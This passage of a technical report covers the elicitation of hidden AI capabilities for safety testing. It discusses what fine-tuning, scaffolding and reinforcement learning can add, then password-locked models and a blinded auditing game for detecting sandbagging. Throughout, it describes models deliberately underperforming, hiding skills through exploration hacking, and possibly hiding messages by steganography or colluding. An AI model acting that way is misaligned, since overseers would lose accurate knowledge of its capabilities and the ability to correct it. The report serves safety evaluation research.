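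A tester who scores a model at several amounts of help can fit a slope instead of relying on two scores, as Cai and colleagues did for learning aptitude. According to Harvard's summary of a 1989 paper by Willett, one or two extra rounds of testing can greatly improve the reliability of measured change, depending on how they are spaced. Spacing matters because the points at the ends of a line contribute most to the precision of its slope. If a tester has scores for no hints and two hints, adding a score for one hint doesn't make the slope more precise, although it helps show whether the line is straight. Adding a score for four hints instead cuts the standard error of the slope by about half, if the line stays straight that far.

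## Can an assisted score bound what fine-tuning or scaffolding adds?

Suppose a tester has run her controls and found that a model solves 52% of her tasks with her help, give or take seven points. A developer deciding whether to release the model needs to know what it could do with someone else's help. To infer that from her score, the tester needs an argument with five premises.

1. With help of a stated strength, the model scores $s$ on a set of tasks.
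2. That help is at least as effective as anything a later user can apply within a stated budget of money, time, data and computing.
3. The tasks stand in for the dangerous one, so a model that could do the dangerous task would do at least as well on them.
4. The tester's training signal reaches what the model can do, so the model has no skill in reserve that it would show only later.
5. A margin $m$ covers measurement error and methods that people invent after the test.

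If all five hold, performance on the dangerous task stays below $s+m$. With $h$ for the tester's help and $u$ for any help within the user's budget, the reasoning runs

$$\text{danger}(u)\;\le\;\text{test}(u)\;\le\;\text{test}(h)+m_{\text{later}}\;\le\;s+m_{\text{error}}+m_{\text{later}}.$$

The first step relies on the choice of tasks. The middle step compares the two kinds of help, and it also fails if the model performs worse for the tester than it would for the user. The last step relies on the statistics of the test.

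The argument is valid, but the tester measures only the score directly. If she were 90% sure of each premise, and the premises were independent, she could be only 59% sure that all five were true. If one were false, she would have no good reason to rely on the ceiling, though it might still hold, since a user with better methods may gain nothing from them.

Even a careful test can use the wrong tasks. Redwood Research describes how a developer starts from a measure of risk, such as the number of backdoors a model inserts into company code in a month, and builds a proxy task that resembles the real one or includes its easier components. Easier components can help set an upper bound, because a model that can't do a necessary part of a task can't do the whole task. But a part is necessary only if the task can't be done without it. A tester might conclude that a model can't break into a network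 because it can't find new flaws in the software, and a user might then get in by having the model trick an employee into giving up a password.

### Bounding people and bounding the model

Redwood Research separates two dangers that an assisted test may have to bound. The first is that people will modify the model or build better software around it. To bound this, the tester tries to get more out of the model than they could, which Redwood Research calls human-bounding elicitation. The second is that something in the model's inputs after deployment will trigger behaviour that the test did not. Redwood Research calls the method for bounding this generalization-bounding elicitation. Testers use prompts, scaffolds and fine-tuning for both, but they need different evidence that each has worked.

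In both cases, the tester replaces the person or model she is worried about with one that is at least as dangerous, and measures the replacement. For users, the replacement is a red team, a group of people who play the attacker. Redwood Research imagines a team of 100 full-time contractors standing in for lone-wolf terrorists. The team outnumbers the likely pool of such terrorists, and its members are probably more skilled. If the team can't get a dangerous result, a lone terrorist probably can't either. The developer can also give the team a helpful-only model, which isn't trained to refuse requests, and let the team fine-tune a model that the public can only prompt.

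This comparison of labour and skills is convincing for a small group of attackers, but no team outmatches everybody who might work on a model. Redwood Research thinks a developer probably can't find a stand-in for "the entirety of the ML research community". It adds that the red team should stay ahead of the terrorists as methods improve, because both can read the same published research. Even so, a score the team recorded a year ago doesn't reflect methods developed since. The comparison therefore supports a ceiling only while the model and the methods around it stay fixed, which Redwood Research calls a stationary deployment.

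### Demonstrations as a forecast of fine-tuning

Fine-tuning takes more work than writing a prompt, so testers would like to infer what it would add from how a model does with a few demonstrations in its prompt. Cui and Sachan found some agreement between the two, but only checked one model. Zeng, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?*, compared 50 versions of a model with 1 billion weights. They made the versions by continuing the model's training in different ways, varying the training objective, the mix of sources and the filtering of the text. They then fine-tuned each version on three kinds of task.

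Zeng and colleagues checked whether a measurement made before fine-tuning predicted which of two versions did better after it, for each of the 1,225 possible pairs. One measurement was perplexity, which is low when a model predicts ordinary text well. The others in the table are scores with one or five demonstrations in the prompt. Guessing would be right half the time.

| Measurement before fine-tuning | Commonsense reasoning (%) | Questions with documents supplied (%) | Questions from memory (%) |
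|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 33 | 38 | 35 |
| Demonstrations, same kind of task | 57 | 77 | 47 |
| Demonstrations, questions with documents | 70 | 77 | 70 |

Perplexity was wrong about two times in three when used to predict which of two versions would do better after fine-tuning. Scores with demonstrations on the same kind of task predicted the better version fairly well for one kind of task, poorly for another and worse than guessing for the third. Scores on questions with documents worked reasonably well for all three, but Zeng and colleagues had to fine-tune every version to find this out. A classifier that combined five measurements was right 73–75% of the time. Its accuracy was near chance for the fifth of pairs with the closest results after fine-tuning and about 90% for the fifth with the largest differences.

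Even if assisted scores perfectly predicted how models rank after fine-tuning, they would not give an upper bound on the fine-tuned scores. If one model scores 30% with demonstrations and another scores 20%, we would know only that the first will still be ahead after fine-tuning. The two could finish at 35% and 25%, or at 95% and 90%. Demonstrations can help a tester choose which of several saved copies to fine-tune, but she still has to fine-tune one to learn how high it scores.

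Sharma (2025), in *Eliciting Fine-Tuned Transformer Capabilities via Inference-Time Techniques*, offers a formal argument that prompting can do the work of fine-tuning. The idea is to put the fine-tuning examples into the base model's prompt, followed by the new question $x$. The theorem states that for any tolerance $\varepsilon$ there is a prompting technique $T$, with enough examples, such that

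$$\mathrm{TV}\big(P_{\text{base}}(y\mid x,T),\,P_{\text{fine}}(y\mid x)\big)\le\varepsilon.$$

TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two models give to any set of answers. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.05, the prompted model's success rate on a question is within five percentage points of the fine-tuned model's.

The theorem assumes unlimited computing power, an unlimited prompt and access to the fine-tuning data. In Sharma's worst-case calculation, matching the next token in 100 contexts to within 0.1 takes about 4.6 billion examples, far more than fit in the million-token prompts he cites. Easier cases need far fewer, about 500 for a simple linear classifier, but Sharma reports no experiments.

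A more serious weakness is that the proof relies on a result that transformers, the type of network behind language models, can simulate any computer program if they have unlimited resources. This result shows that suitable weights exist, but not that a particular model has them. If their existence were enough, the theorem would apply equally to an untrained network. For limited prompts, Sharma adds an error term for how imperfectly the model learns from its prompt and assumes this error is small, but the tester needs to know how large it is. Even if some prompt does match fine-tuning, the tester can't be sure she has found it.

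### The base model as a ceiling

Repeated attempts might give a ceiling on what a model could do after reinforcement learning, without any training. Reinforcement learning rewards a model's own successful answers, so perhaps it only increases the frequency of answers that the model already gives occasionally. If so, a problem that the base model (here, the model before reinforcement learning) never solves in hundreds of attempts would stay unsolved afterwards. The share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts is called pass@$k$.

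Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, provided the best-known evidence for this view. They compared base models with versions that other researchers had trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The trained versions did better in a single attempt, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion weights led by about nine points at 128 attempts.

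Training can raise a model's average score and still make some problems harder for it to solve. Suppose a model solves one problem in 30% of attempts and another in 2%, and training changes these rates to 90% and 0.1%. The average rises from 16% to 45%, but the chance of solving the second problem at least once in 256 attempts falls from 99% to 23%. Yue and colleagues observed this pattern in one of their training runs, where the single-attempt score rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, fell.

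With so many attempts, a model might reach the right number by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the base model's reasoning on problems it rarely solved. At least one solution was sound for 24 of 25 such problems from GSM8K and for five of six from the AIME 2024 competition. Luck is also unlikely to explain correct answers in programming, where an answer has to pass a set of tests. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports a smaller check on 29 GSM8K problems that a 1.5-billion-weight model solved only after reinforcement learning. The base model solved all 29 within 64 attempts.

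This is not a ceiling on fine-tuning in general. Yue and colleagues also tested a model trained on solutions from the stronger DeepSeek-R1, and its pass@$k$ curve stayed well above the base model's. A user who can get solutions from a stronger model can therefore use them to train the base model beyond what it finds by itself.

#### Borrowing a few words

Later experiments have weakened the claim for reinforcement learning too. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) ran a base model with 4 billion weights alongside its trained version on 120 AIME problems. In their hybrid, the base model writes the answer, but the trained model chooses the next token wherever the two models disagree about the most probable one, which is about 4% of tokens.

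| Attempts | Base model (%) | After reinforcement learning (%) | Hybrid (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.3 | 19.8 | 19.0 |
| 16 | 31.0 | 39.4 | 41.7 |
| 64 | 43.3 | 51.9 | 54.7 |
| 256 | 61.6 | 61.4 | 67.5 |

The base and trained models score about the same at 256 attempts, much as Yue and colleagues would predict. The hybrid scores higher than both. Its lead over the trained model is statistically significant, but its lead over the base model is less certain, with a 95% interval from −0.3 to 10.7 points. The hybrid also runs two models at every step, so equal numbers of attempts don't mean equal computing. Zhang and colleagues do not claim that reinforcement learning created solutions the base model could never have written. But if the hybrid's lead is real, a tester who measured each model separately with 256 attempts would underestimate what a user could achieve by combining them.

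The same paper shows how hard it can be to guess what will help. The trained model begins its answers with "Alright". When Zhang and colleagues made the base model start with that word and write the rest unaided, it recovered 35% of the single-attempt gain from reinforcement learning. The trained model also often writes "Wait", but inserting that word into the base model's answers by a fixed rule lowered accuracy from 10.0% to 4.5%. Neither word has mathematical content, and a tester with only the base model would have had little reason to try "Alright".

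#### Problems on which every attempt fails

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, explain why ordinary reinforcement learning tends to stay within the base model's range. In a common method called GRPO, the model makes several attempts at each problem, and each attempt earns a reward $r_i$ of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Training then strengthens or weakens each attempt according to its advantage over the group,

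$$\hat A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma_r+\epsilon},$$

where $\bar r$ and $\sigma_r$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If every attempt fails, every advantage is zero and the rewards teach the model nothing. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts will fail all of a group of eight 99% of the time. The problems at the edge of its ability therefore contribute almost nothing to its training.

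Cai, Fang and colleagues give a model a little help with problems at that edge. They let it attempt each problem 256 times, then choose ten that it solved only after somewhat more than 32 attempts and ten that it narrowly failed to solve. They fine-tune it on a stronger model's solutions to those 20 problems, continue with ordinary reinforcement learning and repeat the whole procedure twice. Across five models and three mathematics tests, this raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 points over the base models, while ordinary reinforcement learning alone lowered it by 0.5 points.

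The procedure uses only about 60 written solutions, which many users could obtain. The solutions may have taught the models something new, but the assisted score still fails as a ceiling, because the tester's premise concerns what a user can achieve within a budget by any method.

#### Tasks with many steps

The base model is an even less reliable ceiling when a task takes many steps. If a task has ten steps and the base model gets each one right half the time, it completes the task about once in 1,000 attempts, so 64 attempts give it a 6% chance of at least one success. If training raises the success rate of each step to 80%, the model completes the task in 11% of single attempts and almost certainly at least once in 64. One attempt by the trained model is then more likely to succeed than 64 by the base model, even though the base model could already do every step.

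Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, looked for this effect in a model that can search a small collection of documents. For instance, it has to find out who directed a film before it can give the director's nationality. They trained copies of the model on the same 200 problems, either by reinforcement learning or by imitation of expert runs. Each copy then had 64 attempts, with up to five searches per attempt. The table shows how many of 100 problems were solved at least once.

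| Task | Base model | Reinforcement learning | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, no searching | 84 | 84 | 89 |
| Two separate searches | 82 | 86 | 85 |
| Second search depends on the first | 77 | 81 | 73 |

On the last kind of task, the model trained with reinforcement learning solved five problems that the base model had missed and missed one that the base model had solved. Zhai and colleagues take this as evidence that training expanded what the model can do. The evidence is weak, because a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 22% of the time. On the mathematics problems, which the training did not cover, the trained model gained three and lost three.

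*What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports more consistent results. On four tasks, including programming and database queries, the trained models stayed ahead of the base models as the number of attempts grew. Zhu and colleagues also measured how probable the trained model's successful runs were under each model. The base model gave the individual actions in these runs roughly ordinary probabilities, but the whole runs were much more probable under the trained model. The average log ratio was about 228, which is a factor of about $10^{99}$ if the logarithms are natural. This figure exaggerates the difference in ability, because it applies to one exact wording and the base model might solve the task in other words. It does show that a run of plausible steps can be too improbable as a whole to ever be sampled in practice.

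Training seems mostly to have improved the models' recovery from mistakes, since their individual actions were not generally better. When Zhu and colleagues inserted a wrong action, the trained model still succeeded in 38.5% of programming cases, compared with 22.9% for the base model. Recovery takes extra turns, so under a tight turn limit the advantage of training shrank and sometimes reversed. A tester who limits turns to save money could therefore miss an improvement that a user who allows more turns would find.

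#### Where the ceiling holds

*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) may reconcile these results. In its controlled experiments, reinforcement learning raised pass@128 above the base model's only when the original training had not covered the task heavily and the practice problems were at the edge of what the model could do. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, likewise concludes that the outcome depends on how close the base model already is to the task. This would explain why the ceiling held best in school and competition mathematics, which fill the training data. It is a problem for safety testing, because many dangerous tasks are long, involve tools and probably appear less often in that data.

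The base model's success rate over many attempts may still provide a weaker but useful ceiling on the trained model's success rate in one attempt, which is the relevant figure if a failed attempt would expose the attacker. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the base model reached 61.6% with 256 attempts, far above the trained model's 19.8% with one. Yue and colleagues found gaps of more than 40 points for all six training algorithms they compared. However, a ceiling this loose will often fail to reassure anyone, and the ten-step example shows that a trained model could exceed even this ceiling on a long task.

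### What the training signal can miss

An assisted score can be too low even if nobody modifies the model afterward, because the tester's own training may fail to bring out a skill that the model would later use. One reason is that human demonstrations teach a model to work as people do. Redwood Research points to RE-Bench, a test of AI research tasks, on which AI agents checked their score about eight times as often as the human experts did. An agent trained to imitate the experts would probably lose this habit, even though it suits the agent.

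Zhai and colleagues' experiment contains a possible example. On the tasks with dependent searches, the copy fine-tuned to imitate expert runs failed seven problems that the base model had solved and solved three that it had failed. A copy trained by reinforcement learning on the same 200 problems solved nine that the imitating copy missed, and missed only one that the imitating copy solved. The expert runs were built from the dataset's notes on which documents mattered, not from recordings of people at work, so they may have been poor examples to imitate. Still, a tester who had fine-tuned only on those runs would have recorded a lower score than the base model's.

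People can partly make up for this with effort. They can spend a week demonstrating a task that an agent does in five minutes, or judging the agent's work. The extra effort stops helping once they can no longer recognise the model's best work as good.

Reinforcement learning doesn't require demonstrations, but it can reinforce only what the model tries. A model could hide a skill by avoiding the strategies that would reveal it, which researchers call exploration hacking. Its training record would look the same as that of an honest model that never found those strategies. In both cases, all the attempts in each group would fail, leaving no differences in reward to learn from.

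The obvious remedy is to tell the model which strategy to try and check that it does. Redwood Research suggests automating this with one model that proposes the strategies people would suggest after long thought, and another that checks how well the tested model carries them out. If the tested model does suspiciously badly, a person writes the actions instead. The results of Cai, Fang and colleagues are encouraging, since a few outside solutions let training make progress on problems where the model's own attempts kept failing. But their models were not hiding anything, and someone has to know a good strategy before suggesting it. Redwood Research gives the example of steganography, which means hiding messages in innocent-looking text. There are many ways to do it, and people may not guess which ones a model is good at.

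Training also has to cover the tasks on which a model might hold back. Suppose a developer has ten dangerous tasks and randomly uses five for training and five for testing. The model does badly on a test task that involves colluding with another model, and none of the training tasks involved collusion. The model might lack the skill, or it might be holding back only on collusion, which training would not have penalised. With thousands of tasks, a random split would probably put some collusion tasks in both halves, but dangerous tasks are expensive to build.

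If a model holds back on only a few tasks, those results may stand out from the rest of its record, but ordinary training is likely to remove the habit if it holds back on many. Redwood Research finds this reassuring for skills whose level people can predict, such as writing software, and much less so for unfamiliar ones. Experiments on models with deliberately locked skills can test some of these arguments directly.

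### A margin for later methods

We can use statistics to estimate the part of the margin that covers measurement error. The part that covers later methods is a forecast based on cases where people got better results from an existing model.

Some of those gains come from software. A tester with only the weaker of the two ARC-AGI-3 harnesses would have needed a 37-point margin for GPT-6 Astra. On the Linux tasks, a scaffold and guidance worked far better together than apart, so a margin based on separate trials of each would have been much too small.

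Other gains come from new training methods. In 2026, Cai, Fang and colleagues used one to improve five models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B, which Meta and Alibaba had released in 2024. Suppose a tester had measured each model's pass@256 after ordinary reinforcement learning and set a ceiling five points higher to allow for future progress. The new method would have exceeded her ceiling by about five points on average. The paper by Yue and colleagues might have made her more confident in that ceiling, because the evidence in 2025 suggested that reinforcement learning couldn't raise pass@256.

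These cases can't be combined into a yearly rate of improvement, because they involve different tasks and measures, and because people publish the methods that work. Testers could get better evidence by taking models assessed two years ago, applying the best current methods within a realistic user's budget, and recording how far each model now exceeds its old assisted score. Suppose five models exceed theirs by 3, 5, 8, 12 and 30 points. A margin of 12 points would have been enough for four of them. Covering the fifth would take a margin of 30, which would raise a ceiling of 52% to 82%, and a ceiling that high might no longer support a decision to release.

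The budget in the second premise may also buy more over time. A training run that costs $100,000 today may cost $10,000 in a few years, when people whom the tester had left out could afford it. If she states the budget in dollars, her margin has to cover cheaper computing as well as better methods.

### Released weights and hosted models

How far ahead the tester has to forecast depends on who holds the weights. A developer that hosts a model and gives users access only through an interface can test it again. Redwood Research recommends treating the deployment as a series of short periods in which little changes, and repeating the assisted test with current methods in each one. The margin then has to cover only the progress made between tests. If new methods add ten points a year at a steady pace, testing every three months requires a margin of 2.5 points for them. But progress comes in jumps,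 and a single paper could add that much at once. If a retest shows that the model has become dangerous, the developer can restrict access or withdraw it.

The host also controls some of what users can do with the model. It can refuse to offer fine-tuning, limit the number of attempts and watch for people who make thousands of them. Each restriction makes it easier for a red team to outmatch the users. But users can still build their own scaffolds around an interface, and a hosted model's answers can serve as training data for another model, as DeepSeek-R1's solutions did in the experiment by Yue and colleagues.

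A developer that publishes the weights gives up all of this. It can retest the model, but it can't recall the copies, so a bad result comes too late to prevent anything. Users can fine-tune away refusals, make any number of attempts and combine the model with others, as Zhang and colleagues did. The margin has to cover every method that anyone invents while the model is still worth misusing. That period may end when stronger models become just as easy to get, but the developer doesn't know when that will happen. The tester also has to stand in for the whole research community again. For released weights, the argument therefore rests mostly on a forecast, and a sensible tester would want the assisted score far below the dangerous level.

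A hosted model stays in the easier category only while its weights are secure. If someone steals them, the developer can no longer restrict or withdraw the model, and a margin chosen to last three months has to last indefinitely.

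## Trials on models with a known hidden capability

An assisted score can serve as a ceiling only if the tester's training brings out everything the model can do, and nobody can check this with an ordinary model. If fine-tuning raises a score from 20% to 50%, the model's real limit could be 50% or 90%. Researchers therefore build models whose hidden skill they can measure. They take a model that is good at a task and train it to do badly unless the prompt contains a password. They then try to recover the skill without the password and compare the resulting score with the model's score when the password is used.

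### How a password lock works

Greenblatt and colleagues introduced these password-locked models in 2024. They collected answers to the same kind of problem from a strong model and a much weaker one, then fine-tuned a model to answer like the strong one when a password appeared at both ends of the prompt, and like the weak one otherwise. The password was a sentence telling the model that the problem was special and that it should read carefully. Four out of five weak examples contained a wrong password, such as a string of digits or a remark about swordfish, presumably to teach the model to respond only to the correct sentence and not to any extra text.

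Without the password, the model still attempts each problem but does about as badly as the weak model. It has the skill in the sense defined earlier, because a prompt with the password brings the skill out and the password contains nothing about the subject.

A technique's success can be expressed as the share of the hidden performance it recovers:

$$R=\frac{a_{\text{after}}-a_{\text{locked}}}{a_{\text{password}}-a_{\text{locked}}}.$$

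Here $a_{\text{locked}}$ is the score without the password, $a_{\text{password}}$ is the score with it, and $a_{\text{after}}$ is the score without the password after the technique is applied. If a model scores 10% when locked, 60% with the password and 50% after fine-tuning, fine-tuning has recovered 80% of what was hidden.

### One demonstration or several hundred

Greenblatt and colleagues locked models on four main tasks and then fine-tuned them on good demonstrations, mostly answers by GPT-4 or reference answers from the dataset.

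| Task | Locked model | Weak model it imitates | Score after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing programs | DeepSeek-Coder 7B | Pythia-1B | near the password score after a few demonstrations |
| Mathematics | DeepSeek-Math 7B | Pythia-1B | near the password score after a few demonstrations |
| Explaining errors in programs | DeepSeek-Coder 7B | Pythia-1B | rises quickly but stays well below the password score |
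| Multiple-choice questions (MMLU) | Mistral-7B | Pythia-7B | near the password score after a few hundred demonstrations |

On the tasks with long answers, training on a single demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations did little better than four. A model can't learn to program in general from one program, so the training must have brought out a skill the model already had. With ordinary models, researchers have to infer this from measures such as excess description length.

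Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that multiple-choice questions took more examples because each answer contains little information and is easy to memorise. A model trained repeatedly on four questions with the answers A, C, C and B can learn those four letters without changing how it answers anything else. Memorising a whole program without also picking up the habit of writing working code is much harder.

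The shortfall on explaining errors came from the demonstrations, which used reference explanations. These were worse than the explanations written by the strong model, trained by reinforcement learning, whose answers were used to build that lock. When the researchers fine-tuned on the strong model's explanations instead, the score came very close to the score with the password.

Weaker demonstrations were a more serious problem. Greenblatt and colleagues also fine-tuned the locked models on answers from Llama 7B, which were often wrong. The locked models ended up better than Llama 7B but often far below their own scores with the password, and more demonstrations didn't close the gap. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this weakens the conclusions from Anthropic's 2024 tests of Claude 3, in which the company fine-tuned the model on demonstrations from an earlier version of Claude. Testers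 will face the same difficulty whenever a model's hidden skill exceeds that of any person or model available to demonstrate it.

As a control, the locked models were fine-tuned on the weak model's answers, which should not have improved their scores. Scores rose slightly on two of the four tasks, so even training on poor answers weakened some of the locks a little. The rise was much smaller than the one from good demonstrations, so it doesn't explain the main result.

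### Transfer between locked skills

Testers often have demonstrations for only part of what they want to measure. Greenblatt and colleagues therefore fine-tuned the model on 512 demonstrations from one area and tested it on others. In mathematics, training on one group of topics or one level of difficulty unlocked the rest completely. When they locked a single model on both programming and mathematics, demonstrations of one also unlocked the other. Transfer between subjects in the multiple-choice test was less consistent.

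Training on one area also unlocked others when each area had its own password, although these locks were of poorer quality, as the models did better than intended without a password and worse than intended with one. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that a model represents giving correct answers in general more strongly than giving correct answers in biology, so training on biology changes its behaviour everywhere. If so, a safety tester could unlock dangerous tasks by demonstrating harmless ones. But a model that holds back on only one kind of task may not behave this way.

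### Rewards without demonstrations

If nobody can demonstrate a task well, a tester may still be able to recognise a correct answer and reward it. Greenblatt and colleagues used one such method, called expert iteration. The locked model writes 640 answers, the researchers fine-tune it on the best 64, and the process repeats up to 50 times. A few lucky answers in the first round can be enough for the model to start improving.

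This recovered most of the hidden performance in programming and in explaining errors, but it worked less well in mathematics. Pythia-1B is so bad at mathematics that a model imitating it rarely produced a good solution to reward. A model locked to output random tokens produced no good solutions to reward.

A few mediocre demonstrations can help recover a hidden skill. When Greenblatt and colleagues fine-tuned on answers from a model of intermediate strength before using reinforcement learning, scores often became high in fewer steps than with reinforcement learning alone. In *Exploration Hacking* (2026), reinforcement learning failed to recover a strongly locked programming skill, but fine-tuning on selected solutions from a smaller, trusted model recovered all of it within about 100 training steps. A tester who has tried only reinforcement learning therefore has weak grounds for concluding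 that a skill is absent.

### Harder locks

A technique can succeed because it is powerful or because the lock is weak. Greenblatt and colleagues made no special effort to protect their models against jailbreaks, and they consider the models unsuitable for judging prompt-based techniques. In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) built a stronger lock by adding circuit breaking, which retrains a model to move its internal activations away from their original values. The password then changes how the model represents the question as well as how it answers.

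Hofstätter and colleagues compared prompting, activation steering (adjusting the model's internal activity as it runs) and fine-tuning. The prompting techniques included demonstrations and prefilled answers, in which the tester writes the first words of the model's reply and the model finishes it. On multiple-choice questions about weapons of mass destruction, prompting brought out the hidden skill in both ordinary password-locked models and circuit-broken models, while steering failed. On a programming task, only fine-tuning unlocked the circuit-broken model. Combining techniques seemed to help, and the researchers recommend fine-tuning wherever testers can do it.

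In *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) tested several techniques on Mistral models with both kinds of lock. The table gives the models' accuracy in percent. The "instruct" models had been trained to follow instructions before they were locked.

| Technique | Password-locked, base | Password-locked, instruct | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, instruct |
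|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefilled answer | 57.0 | 50.3 | 60.8 | 25.4 |
| Five demonstrations in the prompt | 57.8 | 51.4 | 26.8 | 28.1 |
| Fine-tuning all weights | 28.2 | 17.8 | 58.4 | 29.4 |
| Fine-tuning an adapter | 39.2 | 21.5 | 55.2 | 34.0 |
| Random noise added to the weights | 15.6 | 15.5 | 0.0 | 0.1 |

Fine-tuning did much worse than prompting on the password-locked models, which seems to contradict the recommendation. The likely reason is a lack of data. Niyigaba and colleagues' main experiments used only four demonstrations for fine-tuning. If the password-locked experiments did too, they used far fewer than the few hundred that Greenblatt and colleagues needed for multiple-choice questions. A ranking of the techniques is therefore misleading unless it states how many demonstrations each one had. Fine-tuning results also varied between runs, with a standard deviation of up to 17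 points.

No technique was best on all four models. A tester who tried only demonstrations in the prompt would have judged the circuit-broken base model barely better than guessing, but a prefilled answer raised its score to 60.8%. The best technique in the table reached only 34% on the circuit-broken instruct model.

Niyigaba and colleagues also looked for signs of sandbagging inside the models by recording which attention heads, the components that pass information between parts of a text, varied together. In four models told to underperform, groups of heads that normally varied together did so less. Switching off the most changed heads restored some of the suppressed performance and lowered accuracy by at most 1.25 points when the model was answering honestly. Training small adjustments to those heads raised the circuit-broken instruct model to 39.2%.

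A tester has to compare the model in an honest state with the model in a sandbagging state to find the relevant heads. The password would produce the honest state, but a tester who had it would not need the technique. Niyigaba and colleagues used prefilled answers instead, because these already recover part of the hidden skill. The comparison would presumably be much less useful if a lock completely resisted prefilled answers.

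In *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier locked models were so easy to unlock that success with them is weak evidence about more capable models. They therefore built one that resists more of the standard techniques. They also check that the model still finds the answers it withholds, because testers would learn nothing about their technique from failing to recover a skill that the lock had destroyed.

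### A blinded audit

The researchers in these experiments knew that each model was hiding something, whereas an auditor in practice doesn't know whether a model is hiding anything. Taylor, Black and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic tested auditors without that knowledge in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025). One team built ten models, five for a practice game and five for the final one. Some sandbagged, meaning that they underperformed unless they received a password, and the rest performed normally. A second team had to identify the sandbagging models.

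A model counted as sandbagging if the password raised its score by at least ten percentage points on at least one test. To win, the auditors had to put the probability of sandbagging at 90% or more for every sandbagging model and at 50% or less for every honest model, and support their accusations with clear evidence. These rules encouraged them to give extreme probabilities.

The practice models were simple. The auditors caught one of the two sandbagging models by reading its answers, became moderately suspicious of the other, and accused none of the honest ones. The final models were much harder to judge.

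| Model | What it did | Auditors' probability of sandbagging, before training (%) | After training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | underperformed on many tests | 25 | 96 |
| Oak | underperformed on security challenges only | 93 | 49 |
| Baobab | honest, but overused double negatives | 92 | 92 |
| Maple | honest, but sometimes switched languages | 91 | 49 |
| Yew | honest, a small model padded to look larger | 95 | 95 |

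#### What the auditors missed

For the first 160 person-hours, the auditors could read answers, try prompts and examine the models' internal activity, but they couldn't train the models. They classified only Oak correctly and concluded that Cedar was the only model fit for release. Cedar was a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that had learned to imitate an 8-billion-parameter one so closely that its mistakes looked like the smaller model's honest mistakes. Prompts meant to expose sandbagging often raised the honest models' scores at least as much as Cedar's.

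Yew was a copy of the same 8-billion-weight model with extra layers that did nothing. The auditors had the original as a trusted reference, but they still found it suspicious that Yew kept repeating commands that had already failed, because they had expected better from a model that size.

Probes, simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activity, detected signs of deception in Cedar. But they also responded to Baobab's double negatives, as its builders had intended, and the auditors didn't trust the probes enough to rely on them.

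#### What training recovered

The auditors then had another 80 person-hours, in which they could fine-tune the models. For each test they tried, they trained on a single correct solution by a stronger model, Claude Opus. Cedar's scores rose sharply, and the auditors correctly changed their minds about it. They also became less suspicious of Maple. But they ran out of time to train any model on the security challenges, where Oak was holding back. Training Oak on other tests had not improved its performance on the challenges, so they wrongly became less suspicious of Oak. In the end, they classified two of the five models correctly.

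After the game, Taylor and colleagues fine-tuned Oak on one solved security challenge, and its score on the challenges rose by about 35 points. A single demonstration of the right task was thus enough to recover the hidden performance of both sandbagging models in the final game on the tests where they sandbagged. The choice of task mattered much more for Oak than for Cedar. A demonstration from a science test had raised Cedar's score on the security challenges by 17 points, while training Oak on unrelated tests raised its score on them by almost nothing. The transfer that Greenblatt and colleagues found in broadly locked models can evidently fail when a model sandbags on only one kind of task. A safety tester who avoids demonstrating dangerous tasks could therefore miss the dangerous skill she is testing for.

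Training the models to stop refusing harmful requests didn't restore the hidden performance either, though it did remove the refusals. Such training had unlocked some password-locked models in earlier research.

#### False alarms

Fine-tuning also raised the scores of some honest models. Baobab gained 10 points on difficult science questions, which helped convince the auditors that it was sandbagging, and the trusted reference model gained 10 points on a set of reasoning tasks. At noughts and crosses, most models rose to nearly 100%, because the computer opponent always played the same way, so a model could win by copying the moves in the demonstration.

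The auditors also trained each model for many passes and kept the version with the largest gain on the test. This would make some honest models look better than they were, because the highest of several scores is partly due to chance, as it is when choosing the best of 20 equally good prompts.

The size of a gain from training doesn't reliably show how much a model was hiding. Training raised Oak's score by about 35 points, but the password raised it by only 13, so by the formula above, training recovered about 270% of the hidden performance. The other 22 or so points must have had another source, such as Oak learning to use the tools or training unlocking ability that the password did not.

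Taylor and colleagues conclude that removing sandbagging may be easier than detecting it, and they recommend that developers fine-tune on the evaluation task itself. For a tester setting an upper bound on a model's capability, mistaking a genuine weakness for sandbagging does little harm, because the bound should include gains from fixing either one. An auditor who wants to know whether a developer or a model has tried to deceive her still needs to tell the two apart.

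Taylor and colleagues decline to give detection rates or statistical guarantees, because they had only ten models and one team of auditors, who could not repeat the game once they knew the answers. Training succeeded on both final sandbagging models, but two models are also too few to establish a reliable success rate. Even if the two had been chosen at random from all sandbagging models, a technique that works on only 22% of such models would succeed on both 5% of the time. They were not chosen at random, since the same team made both from the same Llama model.

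### How far the results carry over

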